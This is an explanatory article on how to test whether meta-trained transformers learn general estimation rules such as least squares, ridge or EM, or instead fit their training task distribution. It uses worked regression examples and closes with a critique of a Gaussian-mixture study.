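# Whether a meta-trained transformer learns a general estimation algorithm or overfits to its training task distribution

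## What is a meta-trained estimator?

An estimator is a rule that takes data and returns a guess at an unknown quantity. The average of a sample is an estimator of a population mean, and the share of heads in a run of coin flips is an estimator of the coin's bias. Statisticians usually derive such rules by hand, but a meta-trained estimator is a neural network that learns its rule through training. Its developers generate millions of small artificial problems with known answers and adjust the network's weights until its guesses are close to those answers. They then freeze the weights, and the network returns an estimate for each new dataset in a single pass, without further fitting.

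Meta-trained estimators are appealing partly because they are fast. The heavy computation happens once, before any real data arrive. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a transformer beat the leading classical estimator on one family of count-data problems, in a tiny fraction of the running time. The drawback is that the estimation rule is implicit in the transformer's weights. It may work on problems unlike those in training, as a textbook method would, or it may fit only the sizes, parameter ranges and inputs that training contained.

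### Tasks, contexts and in-context learning

A task is one statistical problem with its own hidden parameters, such as one coin with its bias. The context is the set of data points from that task that the model receives as input, and the sample size, n, is the number of those points. The training task distribution is the random process that generates the tasks, their data and their sample sizes during training. Meta-training means training one model across many sampled tasks, so that it learns how to estimate rather than the answer to any one task.

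Coin flips show why the training task distribution matters. Suppose ten flips of a coin give seven heads, a share of 0.70. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, so the best guess of the coin's bias is 8/12, or 0.67. If instead only two kinds of coin exist, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers, the same ten flips make the second kind 256 times as likely as the first, and the best guess is just under 0.80. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses both of these coin populations because the best possible predictor for each can be computed exactly and compared with a network.

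In-context learning means solving a task from the data in the context while the weights stay fixed. The term comes from large language models, which can pick up a translation task from a few example pairs in the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes this kind of adaptation from meta-training, which changes the weights across many tasks. Only the network's internal activations change during in-context learning, as it processes one context.

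Some models output the hidden parameters themselves, which *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) calls the explicit or parametric form, while others output only a prediction for a new input. *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms* (Chen, Wu and Fang, 2025) makes the same distinction between learning an estimation algorithm and learning a prediction algorithm. The problem it studies, finding the hidden centres of clusters of points, has no labels to predict.

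### The transformer

Most of the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each data point into a vector, called a token, and passes all the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer's attention step, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the token's content. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Zhao compares attention with a kernel smoother, the classical method that predicts at a point by averaging the labels of nearby points, except that training determines what counts as near. Since averaging works for any number of tokens, the same trained parameters work for contexts of any length. If the architecture adds no information about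 position, shuffling the data points shuffles the outputs in the same way, so the model treats the context as a set. Many regression experiments instead use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, making the context a sequence.

### Meta-training, step by step

Chen and colleagues write the procedure out as two short algorithms. Stripped of the details of their cluster problem, the loop runs as follows.

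1. Draw hidden parameters at random. This creates a task.
2. Draw a sample size n.
3. Draw n data points from the task.
4. Feed the data points to the model and read off its estimate.
5. Score the estimate with a loss, for instance the squared distance to the true parameters, which the program knows because it drew them in step 1.
6. Average the loss over a batch of tasks and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
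7. Throw the tasks away and start again with new ones.

Chen and colleagues use 64 tasks per update for a million updates, or 64 million tasks in total. A closely related method in statistics, called neural Bayes estimation, does not require a transformer.

Step 2 matters because a network that trains at a single sample size learns a rule for that size. *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators* (2022) demonstrates this by estimating the variance of a normal distribution. Networks trained only on datasets of 5 points, or only on datasets of 150, came close to the best possible estimator only at the size they were trained on. The paper's remedy was to draw the size uniformly between 1 and 150. *Neural Bayes estimation and selection for complex bivariate extremal dependence models* (2025) adopts the same remedy and draws the size independently of the parameters, so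 that n gives no information about them.

### Linear regression as a testbed

Most of the controlled experiments use linear regression. A task is a vector $w$ of $D$ numbers, and each data point is a pair $(x, y)$ with

$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon,$$

where the entries of $x$ come from a standard normal distribution and the noise $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The model receives some pairs and a new $x$, and has to predict the new $y$. In the standard version, by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, $D$ is 8, a sequence holds up to 16 pairs and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. Their main model has 8 layers and trains on 256 sequences per update for 500,000 updates, or 128 million sequences in all.

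The causal mask saves them the separate draw of a sample size. The model predicts every $y$ in the sequence from the pairs before it, so one sequence of 16 pairs contains 16 regression problems, with sample sizes from 0 to 15. Write $S_k$ for the first $k-1$ pairs together with the input $x_k$, $f_\theta$ for the transformer with weights $\theta$, and $p$ for the distribution that supplies the training vectors. The training loss is then

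$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data} \mid w} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( f_\theta(S_k) - y_k \bigr)^2 \right],$$

with $K = 16$. The outer average runs over tasks and the inner one over the data that a task generates. No computer evaluates these averages exactly; the sampled batches approximate them.

This problem is useful because the best possible answer has a formula for several choices of $p$. An experimenter can therefore measure a transformer's error and also check which estimator's predictions it matches. Researchers still use this testbed. For example, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026) takes its setting from Raventós and colleagues.

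The current setup dates from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), in which Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on linear functions in 20 dimensions. They used 64 prompts per update for 500,000 updates, with a new function for each prompt. On new functions from the same distribution, the transformers' error was close to that of least squares. The underlying idea is older. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues explained the success of meta-learned strategies as Bayesian inference, with the computation done in advance during training. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) applied that idea to transformers trained on datasets drawn from a prior.

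### Least squares, ridge and the memorising predictor

Stack the inputs of a context as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. Ordinary least squares, which Legendre published first and Gauss later justified, picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared errors on the context:

$$\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

It makes no assumption about which vectors are likely. As a result, it has no unique answer when the context holds fewer pairs than $w$ has entries, and it fits the noise closely when there are only slightly more.

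Ridge regression adds a constant $\lambda > 0$ that pulls the estimate towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula gives an answer at every sample size, and the pull fades as data accumulate.

The Bayes estimator starts from a prior, a distribution $p(w)$ that states how likely each vector is before any data arrive. It is the estimator with the lowest average error when tasks really do come from that prior. For squared error it equals the posterior mean, the average of all candidate vectors weighted by prior probability and by fit to the data:

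$$\hat w_{\text{Bayes}} = \frac{\int w \, p(w) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\, dw}{\int p(w) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\, dw}.$$

If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$ in each entry, the integral gives ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The estimate is therefore pulled more strongly towards zero when the data are noisier or the prior is narrower. In the testbed $\tau^2$ is 1, so the right $\lambda$ is the noise variance, 0.25.

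Now let the prior be a finite list of $M$ training vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, all equally likely. The integral turns into a sum, and the result is the memorising predictor:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad q_i \propto \exp\!\left( -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j \bigl( y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j \bigr)^2 \right).$$

The memorising predictor gives each training vector a weight $q_i$ according to how well that vector fits the context, and the weights sum to one. With an empty context, it returns the plain average of the training vectors. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) points out that ridge regression and the memorising predictor carry out the same Bayesian averaging, with ridge regression using a continuous Gaussian prior and the memorising predictor using a discrete set of seen tasks.

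An example with a single slope shows how far the memorising predictor can be from least squares and ridge. Take two data points, (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), and noise variance 0.25. Least squares gives 4.8/5 = 0.96, and ridge with $\lambda = 0.25$ gives 4.8/5.25, about 0.91. If the training list held only the slopes −1, 0.5 and 2, the memorising predictor places more than 99.9% of its weight on 0.5 and returns 0.50. If the true slope is 0.9, a longer context puts even more weight on 0.5, the nearest slope on the list, while least squares and ridge approach 0.9.

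### Why training favours the Bayes estimator

Meta-training minimises average error over tasks from the training task distribution, and the estimator with the lowest average error over a distribution of tasks is, by definition, the Bayes estimator for it. Raventós and colleagues derive the regression case in a few lines. Fix a context $S$, including the new input $x$. Many different tasks could have produced it, and the expected squared error splits into two parts:

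$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(S) - y)^2 \mid S\bigr] = \bigl(f(S) - \mathbb{E}[y \mid S]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y \mid S).$$

The second part does not depend on the model. The first part is zero when the output equals $\mathbb{E}[y \mid S]$, the average of $y$ over all tasks and noise that could have produced this context. Because $y$ is linear in $w$, that average is the posterior mean of $w$ multiplied by $x$. So the Bayes estimator whose prior is the training task distribution minimizes the loss, whatever that distribution is.

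*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) states the result for a general loss, not only squared error, and the Bayes estimator depends on the loss used. Genewein and colleagues prove a version for models that output probabilities. They show that the excess of a model's expected loss over the minimum measures the distance between its predictions and the Bayesian ones, and is zero only when they coincide. For the predictions to match, they note, the network must be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian predictor, and training must converge fully. Limited data, imperfect optimisation or inputs from outside the training distribution can all break the match.

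The loss therefore doesn't measure accuracy on tasks that the training task distribution does not produce. Training can still produce a general estimator, meaning one that stays accurate across a stated class of tasks whether or not training covered them, if the training prior is broad enough. Cannella and colleagues prove this for a problem in which each of the n counts in a dataset has its own hidden rate, and the rates follow an unknown distribution on a bounded range. Their training prior generates distributions by drawing a handful of rates uniformly from the range and giving them random weights. For every true distribution on the range, the gap in average error between the Bayes estimator for this prior and an estimator that knows the true distribution shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. This happens because the prior puts some probability near every candidate distribution, so enough data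 can always move the posterior close to the true one. The theorem applies to the ideal Bayes estimator. Cannella and colleagues assume that a trained transformer comes close to it, and they check this assumption numerically.

Training on a finite list of regression vectors gives every other vector zero probability, so the memorising predictor has the lowest achievable training loss. Ridge regression has a higher training loss but predicts far better on new vectors. The difference between the two narrows as the list grows and covers the space more densely. The training loss also hardly constrains the model on contexts from new vectors. Gaussian noise could in principle produce such a context from a vector on the list, so an optimal answer exists even there, but this happens so seldom in training that mistakes on those contexts barely raise the loss. The model's predictions on them therefore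 depend largely on the architecture and the optimiser. Raventós and colleagues studied the conflict between minimising training loss and predicting well on new vectors by varying the number of vectors on the list. In their setup, a transformer that matches ridge regression on new tasks cannot have reached the minimum of its training loss.

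## Which test results would separate a general algorithm from a memorised training regime?

Quite different rules give nearly the same answers on the training task distribution, so a transformer that does well there could have learned any of them. Telling them apart requires tasks on which their answers differ. Each test also needs a benchmark, because a large error may come from a poor estimator or from a hard problem.

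### Three hypotheses

The memorisation hypothesis is that the model stores its training tasks and behaves like the memorising predictor. The broad-prior hypothesis is that it computes the Bayes estimator for a prior covering far more tasks than it was trained on, such as the normal prior behind ridge regression. The general-procedure hypothesis is that it runs a method valid for every task in the problem class, such as least squares for linear functions, so its answers do not depend on the training task distribution.

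*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2026) formalises the general-procedure hypothesis. The model's error must stay below a fixed tolerance for every function in the class, every query in the function's domain and every context with enough noise-free points to determine the function. Least squares meets this standard for linear functions. In-distribution in-context learning, as the paper defines it, requires the same accuracy only for functions and inputs drawn from the training distributions.

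The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for linear regression if the model carries out the hypothesised rule exactly. "New tasks" are vectors newly drawn from the distribution that supplied the training vectors. They are out-of-distribution for a model trained on a finite list of vectors, but in-distribution for a model trained with a fresh vector in every sequence.

| Test | Stored training tasks | Bayes estimator for a broad prior | Procedure for the whole class |
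|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Large error, unless the list is dense | Lowest achievable average error | Slightly higher error, mainly in small samples |
| Parameters outside the training range | Answer stays among the stored tasks | Prior pulls the answer inwards; if the prior ends at the range, so do the answers | Same accuracy as inside the range |
| Larger samples | Answer settles on the best-fitting stored task | Answer approaches the truth if the prior covers it | Answer approaches the truth |
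| Changed inputs | Still right on stored tasks, still wrong on new ones | Still accurate, as far as the new inputs are informative | Still accurate, as far as the new inputs are informative |

The broad-prior column contains conditions because a Bayes estimator gives no weight to tasks outside its prior. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, point out that such an estimator can do no better on an excluded task than pick the nearest allowed one. Some of their transformers did better than that on task directions missing from training, so those models had not converged to the Bayes estimator.

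None of the three hypotheses predicts that a model will fail on a familiar task when the inputs change, because all three formulas take the inputs as given, regardless of how often such inputs occurred in training. A transformer that fails this test has learned to approximate one of the rules only on contexts like those in training. The same is true of a model whose estimates get worse when it receives more data. Either model has overfitted to its training regime, even if it has not stored any tasks.

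### A worked example

Suppose training used only two tasks, $w = -1$ and $w = +1$, with noise variance 0.25. The test context contains four observations at $x = 1$, all with $y = 3$, and the model has to predict $y$ at $x = 1$.

The memorising predictor compares the two stored slopes. The squared residuals add up to 16 for $w = +1$ and 64 for $w = -1$. Dividing by $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$ gives weights proportional to $e^{-32}$ and $e^{-128}$, so $w = +1$ receives practically all the weight and the answer is 1.00. Both slopes fit badly, but this doesn't affect the answer because the formula only compares the stored slopes with each other. Ridge regression with penalty 0.25 gives 12/4.25, or 2.82, and least squares gives 12/4, or 3. With sixteen observations of 3, ridge gives 48/16.25, or 2.95, while the memorising predictor still returns 1.

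Like the normal prior, a uniform prior on slopes between −2 and 2 is much broader than the training list, but its Bayes estimator returns 1.94 from four observations of 3 and 1.98 from sixteen. More data move the estimate towards 2, the edge of the prior, rather than towards 3.

| Context, all at $x = 1$ | Memorising predictor | Bayes, uniform prior on [−2, 2] | Ridge | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
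| Four observations of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Four observations of 3 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 2.82 | 3.00 |
| Sixteen observations of 3 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

A context typical of training, with four observations all equal to 1, barely separates the rules. Their estimates differ by at most 0.06, while noise alone gives the average of four observations a standard deviation of 0.25.

Raising the observations from 1 to 3 triples the predictions of ridge and least squares but doesn't change the memorising predictor's. Naim and colleagues use this property as a test. They multiply all the labels in a context by a factor $\alpha$, then divide the average size of the new predictions by $\alpha$ times the average size of the old ones. This ratio is exactly 1 for every $\alpha$ with both least squares and fixed-penalty ridge, so the test can detect a rule tied to the training scale but can't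 distinguish ridge from least squares.

### Why a general estimator can lose in distribution

In the worked example, the mean squared error of the estimated slope on noisy four-observation contexts from the two training tasks is about 0.0001 for the memorising predictor, 0.059 for ridge and 0.0625 for least squares. When the true slope is 3, the error is 4 for the memorising predictor, 0.087 for ridge and 0.0625 for least squares.

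The memorising predictor easily does better in distribution because it uses the fact that only two slopes ever occur. A general estimator ignores that fact, so a somewhat higher in-distribution error doesn't count against it. If the training list is short, matching the lowest achievable error is a sign of memorisation. Specialisation can also help when tasks come from a continuous range. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on 10-dimensional regression vectors from a limited part of a sphere, and with short contexts these models beat least squares on new vectors from the same part. With long contexts, the model with the narrowest training range lost to least squares.

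A general estimator should recover $w$ exactly when the data are free of noise and there are at least as many examples as unknowns. Least squares normally does so, and no specialised rule can improve on that. The transformer in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples of a 20-dimensional problem and 0.0006 after 40, where least squares has none. *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) likewise reports in-distribution errors that level off orders of magnitude above those of least squares. An error of 0.0006 would be harmless in most uses, but it means that the network only approximates least squares.

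In-distribution error is therefore a poor guide in either direction. Models with equal in-distribution loss can also have very different out-of-distribution errors.

### Benchmarks for a shifted test

A sound test reports the best achievable error on the shifted tasks. Without it, readers can't tell how much of an increase in error comes from the model and how much from harder tasks. Chen and colleagues note, for instance, that their cluster problem becomes much harder as they perturb the cluster centres more strongly. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls a model's departure from the ideal Bayes predictor the Bayes gap. Only this part of the error reflects a shortcoming in the model, because even the ideal predictor would make the rest.

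When there is no formula for the best achievable error, the error of a model trained on the shifted distribution can serve as the benchmark. This comparison also shows whether the architecture can solve the shifted tasks at all. Naim and colleagues trained transformers on noise-free straight lines with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on lines with coefficients between −5 and 5. The mean squared error was 4.29, compared with 0.03 for an identical transformer trained with inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5. The architecture could evidently handle the larger coefficients, so most of the error came from the training range.

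This comparison works only if the retrained model performs well. When Naim and colleagues widened the training range to between −100 and 100, the error exceeded 2,000 even on small coefficients well inside that range. They do not attribute this result to an architectural limit, because the wider range also greatly increases the scale and variance of the targets.

Classical methods are another useful benchmark because theory often determines how they must respond to a shift. Least squares is equally accurate whichever directions the inputs occupy, so a transformer that fails outside its training directions, as those of Hill and colleagues did, isn't running least squares. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to gradient descent, which reaches the solution by many small corrections. How fast it converges depends on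 the singular values of the input matrix, which measure how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. The experiment kept those values unchanged and shifted only the distribution of the targets. Gradient descent would still have worked, but the 12-layer transformer was brittle.

A test for memorisation should compare the model's error with the error that memorisation would produce. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reports that, for a model trained on 10,000 distinct vectors, even the best-matching training vector would give an error of around 0.5 on a new task. The model's error was far lower, so it was not retrieving a single stored vector.

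A transformer could still be using a blurred memory, in which each stored vector stands for a small region around it. To test this, Raventós and colleagues built a smoothed memorising predictor, which replaces each training vector with a normal distribution centred on that vector. They chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. Their transformer still beat this predictor when the number of training vectors was moderate.

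### Agreement between predictions

Two estimators can have the same error and still disagree on every context. If the true slope is 2, answers of 1.5 and 2.5 are equally wrong. Equal error rates are therefore weaker evidence for a shared rule than equal predictions. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, measure agreement with the squared prediction difference. For two rules $A_1$ and $A_2$, a context $S$ and a new input $x'$, it is

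$$\mathrm{SPD}(A_1, A_2) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(A_1(S)(x') - A_2(S)(x')\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Akyürek and colleagues also recover the regression vector implied by a model's answers. They hold the context fixed, collect the model's predictions at many new inputs, fit a linear function to those predictions and compare its coefficients with those of a textbook method. They include underdetermined contexts, such as those with fewer examples than unknowns. This choice matters because several valid learning rules fit such contexts perfectly but predict different values at a new input.

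Agreement measures are especially useful when a shift also changes the difficulty of the problem. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) trained a transformer to decide between two hypotheses about its data, a problem for which the likelihood ratio gives the optimal decision. The experimenters then tripled a nuisance shift, a feature of the data that varies between tasks without bearing on the answer. Accuracy fell from about 78% in training to 64% on the shifted tasks, and the correlation between the model's output and the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio fell from about 0.86 to 0.57. Because the data determine that ratio exactly, the lower correlation cannot be due to extra noise in the answers and shows that the model had moved away from the optimal rule.

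A score that only ranks two candidate rules can mislead. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* uses the relative distance

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}\right),$$

where $h$ is the trained model, $M$ the memorising predictor, $G$ the Bayes estimator for the distribution that supplied the training tasks, and $d$ a distance between predictions. The score is 0 for a model that matches $G$ and 1 for a model that matches $M$. In the worked example with four observations of 3, $M$ answers 1 and $G$, which is ridge, answers 2.82. A model that answered 10 would also score 0, because it is nearer to $G$ than to $M$ by the full distance between them. Absolute distances, which the study reports as well, expose such a case.

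Even perfect agreement between point predictions does not identify the prior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two unknown coefficients and a single observation, $y = 1$ at $x = (1, 1)$. A normal prior and a spike-and-slab prior, which concentrates part of its probability near zero, both give the posterior mean (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 at the new input (1, −1). However, the predicted distribution of $y$ at that input has one peak under the normal prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior.

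Their remedy works for models that output a probability distribution over $y$. They extend a context by drawing new inputs at random and sampling each $y$ from the model's predictions, then fit least squares to the completed sequence. Repeating this many times gives a sample of regression vectors that approximates the model's implicit posterior. Starting from an empty context gives its implicit prior.

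For a transformer trained on eight regression vectors, the recovered prior closely matched the training list. On contexts generated from new vectors, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising predictor's posterior nor the posterior based on the normal prior. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the model really differs from both or whether their method's assumptions fail on such contexts.

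### Gradual and abrupt degradation

Chen and colleagues treat their model's gradual decline in performance on shifted tasks as evidence that it learned an algorithm instead of overfitting. By itself, a gradual decline is weak evidence for this. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so its error just outside the training range must be close to its in-distribution error, whatever rule it has learned.

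Even the memorising predictor, which has stored only two numbers, degrades gradually as the shift grows. In the worked example with four observations, its squared error is 0.01 for a true slope of 1.1, 0.25 for a slope of 1.5 and 1 for a slope of 2. It has a lower error than least squares up to a true slope of about 1.25.

A learned Bayes rule can produce a similar curve. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, the penalty for changed inputs grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the training and test inputs, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that guarantees for transformers can still hold under certain shifts between the training prior and the test tasks. Gradual degradation is therefore compatible with all three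 hypotheses. It helps distinguish them when the model's error rises no faster than the best achievable error, or when its predictions keep matching those of a particular estimator far outside the training range.

An abrupt rise in error is stronger evidence that the transformer has not learned least squares, because least squares has no scale at which it suddenly breaks down. In Naim and colleagues' straight-line experiment, least squares stayed exact at every range, but the transformer's mean squared error rose from 0.000009 on coefficients from the training range to 0.04 when the range doubled and 27 when it was ten times as wide.

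The squared error of kernel ridge regression, a smooth curve-fitting method, rose from 0.002 to 0.23 when the range was ten times as wide. Almost all of this increase comes from the larger scale of the targets. For any method that is linear in the labels, multiplying the targets by ten multiplies the squared error by a hundred, so kernel ridge barely got worse relative to the size of the targets. The transformer's relative error rose from 0.00002 to 0.02 when the range doubled, and then rose more evenly to 0.65. Whether error appears to jump or rise gradually can depend on the normalisation and the axis, so a fair comparison uses the same ones for every method.

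The collapse rules out exact least squares, but it is not evidence of stored tasks, since these transformers saw new functions throughout training. It also resembles what a Bayes estimator confined to the training range would produce. A rule that computes both coefficients of the line exactly and then clips each to between −1 and 1 has a mean squared error of $4(s-1)^3/(9s)$ when the test coefficients lie between $-s$ and $s$. This error is zero at $s = 1$, 5.7 at $s = 5$ and 32 at $s = 10$. The transformer's errors were 4.3 at $s = 5$ and 27 at $s = 10$. An error curve of this shape so cannot rule out the broad-prior hypothesis when the prior ends where the training range does.

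## Did a transformer trained on Gaussian mixtures learn an estimation algorithm?

Gaussian mixtures are a harder testbed than linear regression because the data are unlabeled and no simple formula gives the best answer. Chen and colleagues meta-trained a transformer to estimate such mixtures, then tested it on larger samples and more widely scattered clusters than those used in training. Its performance declined gradually, and they conclude that meta-training "indeed learns an algorithm instead of overfitting to some training distribution". The results show that the transformer estimates mixtures well within its training range, but they provide much less evidence about tasks outside that range.

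### Gaussian mixtures

In a Gaussian mixture with $K$ clusters, or components, each data point is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus normal noise:

$$x_i = \mu_{y_i} + z_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the hidden cluster of point $i$ and equals $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. The centre of cluster $k$ is $\mu_k$, a vector of $d$ numbers. In the main version of the study, the noise $z_i$ has variance 1 in every coordinate. The estimator receives the points without their cluster labels and has to return the $K$ centres and the $K$ probabilities, known as mixing weights.

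A statistician who knew which cluster each point came from could estimate each centre by averaging that cluster's points. In 8 dimensions, the average of 32 points has an expected squared distance of 8/32 = 0.25 from the true centre, so it typically misses by about 0.5. That is close to the best possible error for four equal clusters and 128 points, provided the clusters are far enough apart to tell which points belong to which cluster.

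### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM), the standard method for mixtures, alternates between guessing the memberships and averaging. It starts from provisional centres and weights. The E-step computes the probability that each point came from each cluster:

$$w_k(x_i) = \frac{\pi_k \exp(-\|x_i - \mu_k\|^2/2)}{\sum_j \pi_j \exp(-\|x_i - \mu_j\|^2/2)}.$$

With equal weights and provisional centres at 0 and 4 on a line, for example, a point at 1 counts 98% towards the first centre and 2% towards the second. The M-step then recomputes the parameters from these fractional memberships:

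$$\pi_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_k(x_i), \qquad \mu_k \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i w_k(x_i)\, x_i}{\sum_i w_k(x_i)}.$$

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the estimated mixture, but the estimates can still converge to the wrong centres. Suppose the true centres are 0, 10 and 100, and the current estimates are 5, 100 and 100. The points around 0 and 10 are all much closer to 5 than to 100, so the first estimate stays at their average, 5, and the other two continue to share the cluster at 100.

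*Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proved that bad local maxima exist for every number of components $K \geq 3$, even with unlimited data and well-separated clusters. It also showed that EM started from randomly chosen data points ends at a bad solution with probability at least $1 - e^{-cK}$, for some constant $c > 0$.

In *The EM Algorithm gives Sample-Optimality for Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians*, Kwon and Caramanis (2020) proved that EM converges to the true parameters, up to sampling error, if the clusters are far enough apart and it starts close enough to those parameters. For clusters of equal spread, each starting centre may be off by up to one sixteenth of the smallest distance between true centres. The remaining error shrinks as the sample grows and does not depend on how far apart the centres are. They also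 credit other researchers with proving that EM converges from a random start when there are only two components.

### The spectral method

The spectral method needs no starting point. It uses moments, which are averages of products of the data's coordinates. After a correction for the noise, the second and third moments are

$$M_2 = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mu_k \mu_k^\top, \qquad M_3 = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mu_k \otimes \mu_k \otimes \mu_k,$$

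where $M_2$ is a $d \times d$ matrix and $M_3$ is a $d \times d \times d$ array, called a cubic tensor. The method uses $M_2$ to rescale the coordinates so that the centres correspond to perpendicular directions in the rescaled tensor. It then finds these directions by power iteration: combine the tensor with two copies of a trial vector, normalise the resulting vector and repeat until it stops changing. Each direction yields one centre and its weight.

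Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *Learning mixtures of spherical Gaussians*, showed that a moment method of this kind recovers the parameters without any minimum separation between the centres, as long as the centres are linearly independent. The method therefore cannot handle, for instance, five clusters in a plane. It is also less precise when the centres lie far from the origin, so practitioners often follow it with an iterative method such as EM, as Kwon and Caramanis note.

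### Design of the study

Chen and colleagues' transformer has 12 layers with 4 attention heads each, and represents each token with 128 numbers. Its input is the data points and a code for the number of clusters. Each permitted number of clusters has its own output module, which converts the transformer's output into centres and mixing weights.

Each training task has 2, 3, 4 or 5 clusters with equal probability. The centres are drawn uniformly from the cube $[-5,5]^d$, except that a filter prevents them from collapsing onto one another. The sample size is uniform between $N_0/2$ and $N_0$, where $N_0$ is a setting of the experiment. The loss is the squared error of the centres plus the cross-entropy of the mixing weights. The experiments cover 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions.

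The transformer, EM and the spectral method all receive the true number of clusters, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But EM can also fit mixtures of six or more clusters. The transformer has no output module for six, so what it learned does not work for every number of clusters.

### Performance on the training distribution

On new tasks from the training task distribution, the transformer beat EM when there were three or more clusters and roughly matched the spectral method. This held for both parameter estimation error and clustering accuracy, the share of points assigned to the right cluster.

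This is good evidence that the transformer estimates the centres from the context. About 16 million of its 64 million training tasks had two clusters. Two centres in 8 dimensions are described by 16 numbers, and even 16 million random tasks cover a 16-dimensional space thinly. By a rough calculation, the nearest training task would miss each centre by at least 2.5, whereas averaging the points in each cluster, with memberships known, would miss by 0.35 at a sample size of 128. A model that looked up the nearest stored task therefore could not match the accuracy of a competent estimator.

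The transformer's advantage over EM is harder to interpret because it appears exactly where EM gets stuck in local maxima. Chen and colleagues do not state how they initialised the EM baseline or whether they restarted it. Restarts matter a great deal because, with five equally large, well-separated clusters, five randomly chosen data points fall into five different clusters less than 4% of the time. A hundred restarts would include at least one such start about 98% of the time, and the run with the highest likelihood would usually be the best. A transformer could beat a poorly started EM simply because it had learned in training where centres tend to lie.

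The likelihood results are also evidence against the transformer running EM internally. Its estimates had a likelihood comparable to that of both classical methods in 2 and 8 dimensions, but lower than both in 32 and 128 dimensions. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because EM maximises the likelihood, while the transformer's training objective does not include it. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that the network computes something other than a converged EM solution.

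Chen and colleagues also trained a version for clusters whose spread differs between coordinates, and it compared with EM in much the same way. The training recipe can therefore be adapted to another type of task. But because this version was trained on the new type, its results don't show how a fixed model handles unfamiliar tasks.

### Testing on larger samples

The sample-size experiment tests models trained with $N_0$ equal to 32, 64 and 128 on datasets of 128 points. This size is in-distribution for the $N_0 = 128$ model. It is twice the largest training size for the $N_0 = 64$ model, which trained on 32 to 64 points, and four times the largest for the $N_0 = 32$ model, which trained on 16 to 32 points. Chen and colleagues report that the two models tested out of distribution degrade gracefully compared with the one tested in distribution.

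A model could appear to degrade gracefully while gaining nothing from the additional data. Suppose it picks 32 of the 128 points at random, ignores the rest and applies a rule that works only for 32 points. With four equal clusters in 8 dimensions and known memberships, it would average 8 points per cluster and miss each centre by about 1.0. A model that used all 128 points would miss by about 0.5. Both errors are small compared with the typical distance between two centres in these tasks, which is 11.5 before any displacement.

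The informative comparison is between one model's errors at different sample sizes. If the model with $N_0 = 32$ makes a smaller error at 128 points than at 32, it is using information from the extra points. If its error halves, it is using about as much of that information as an ideal estimator would.

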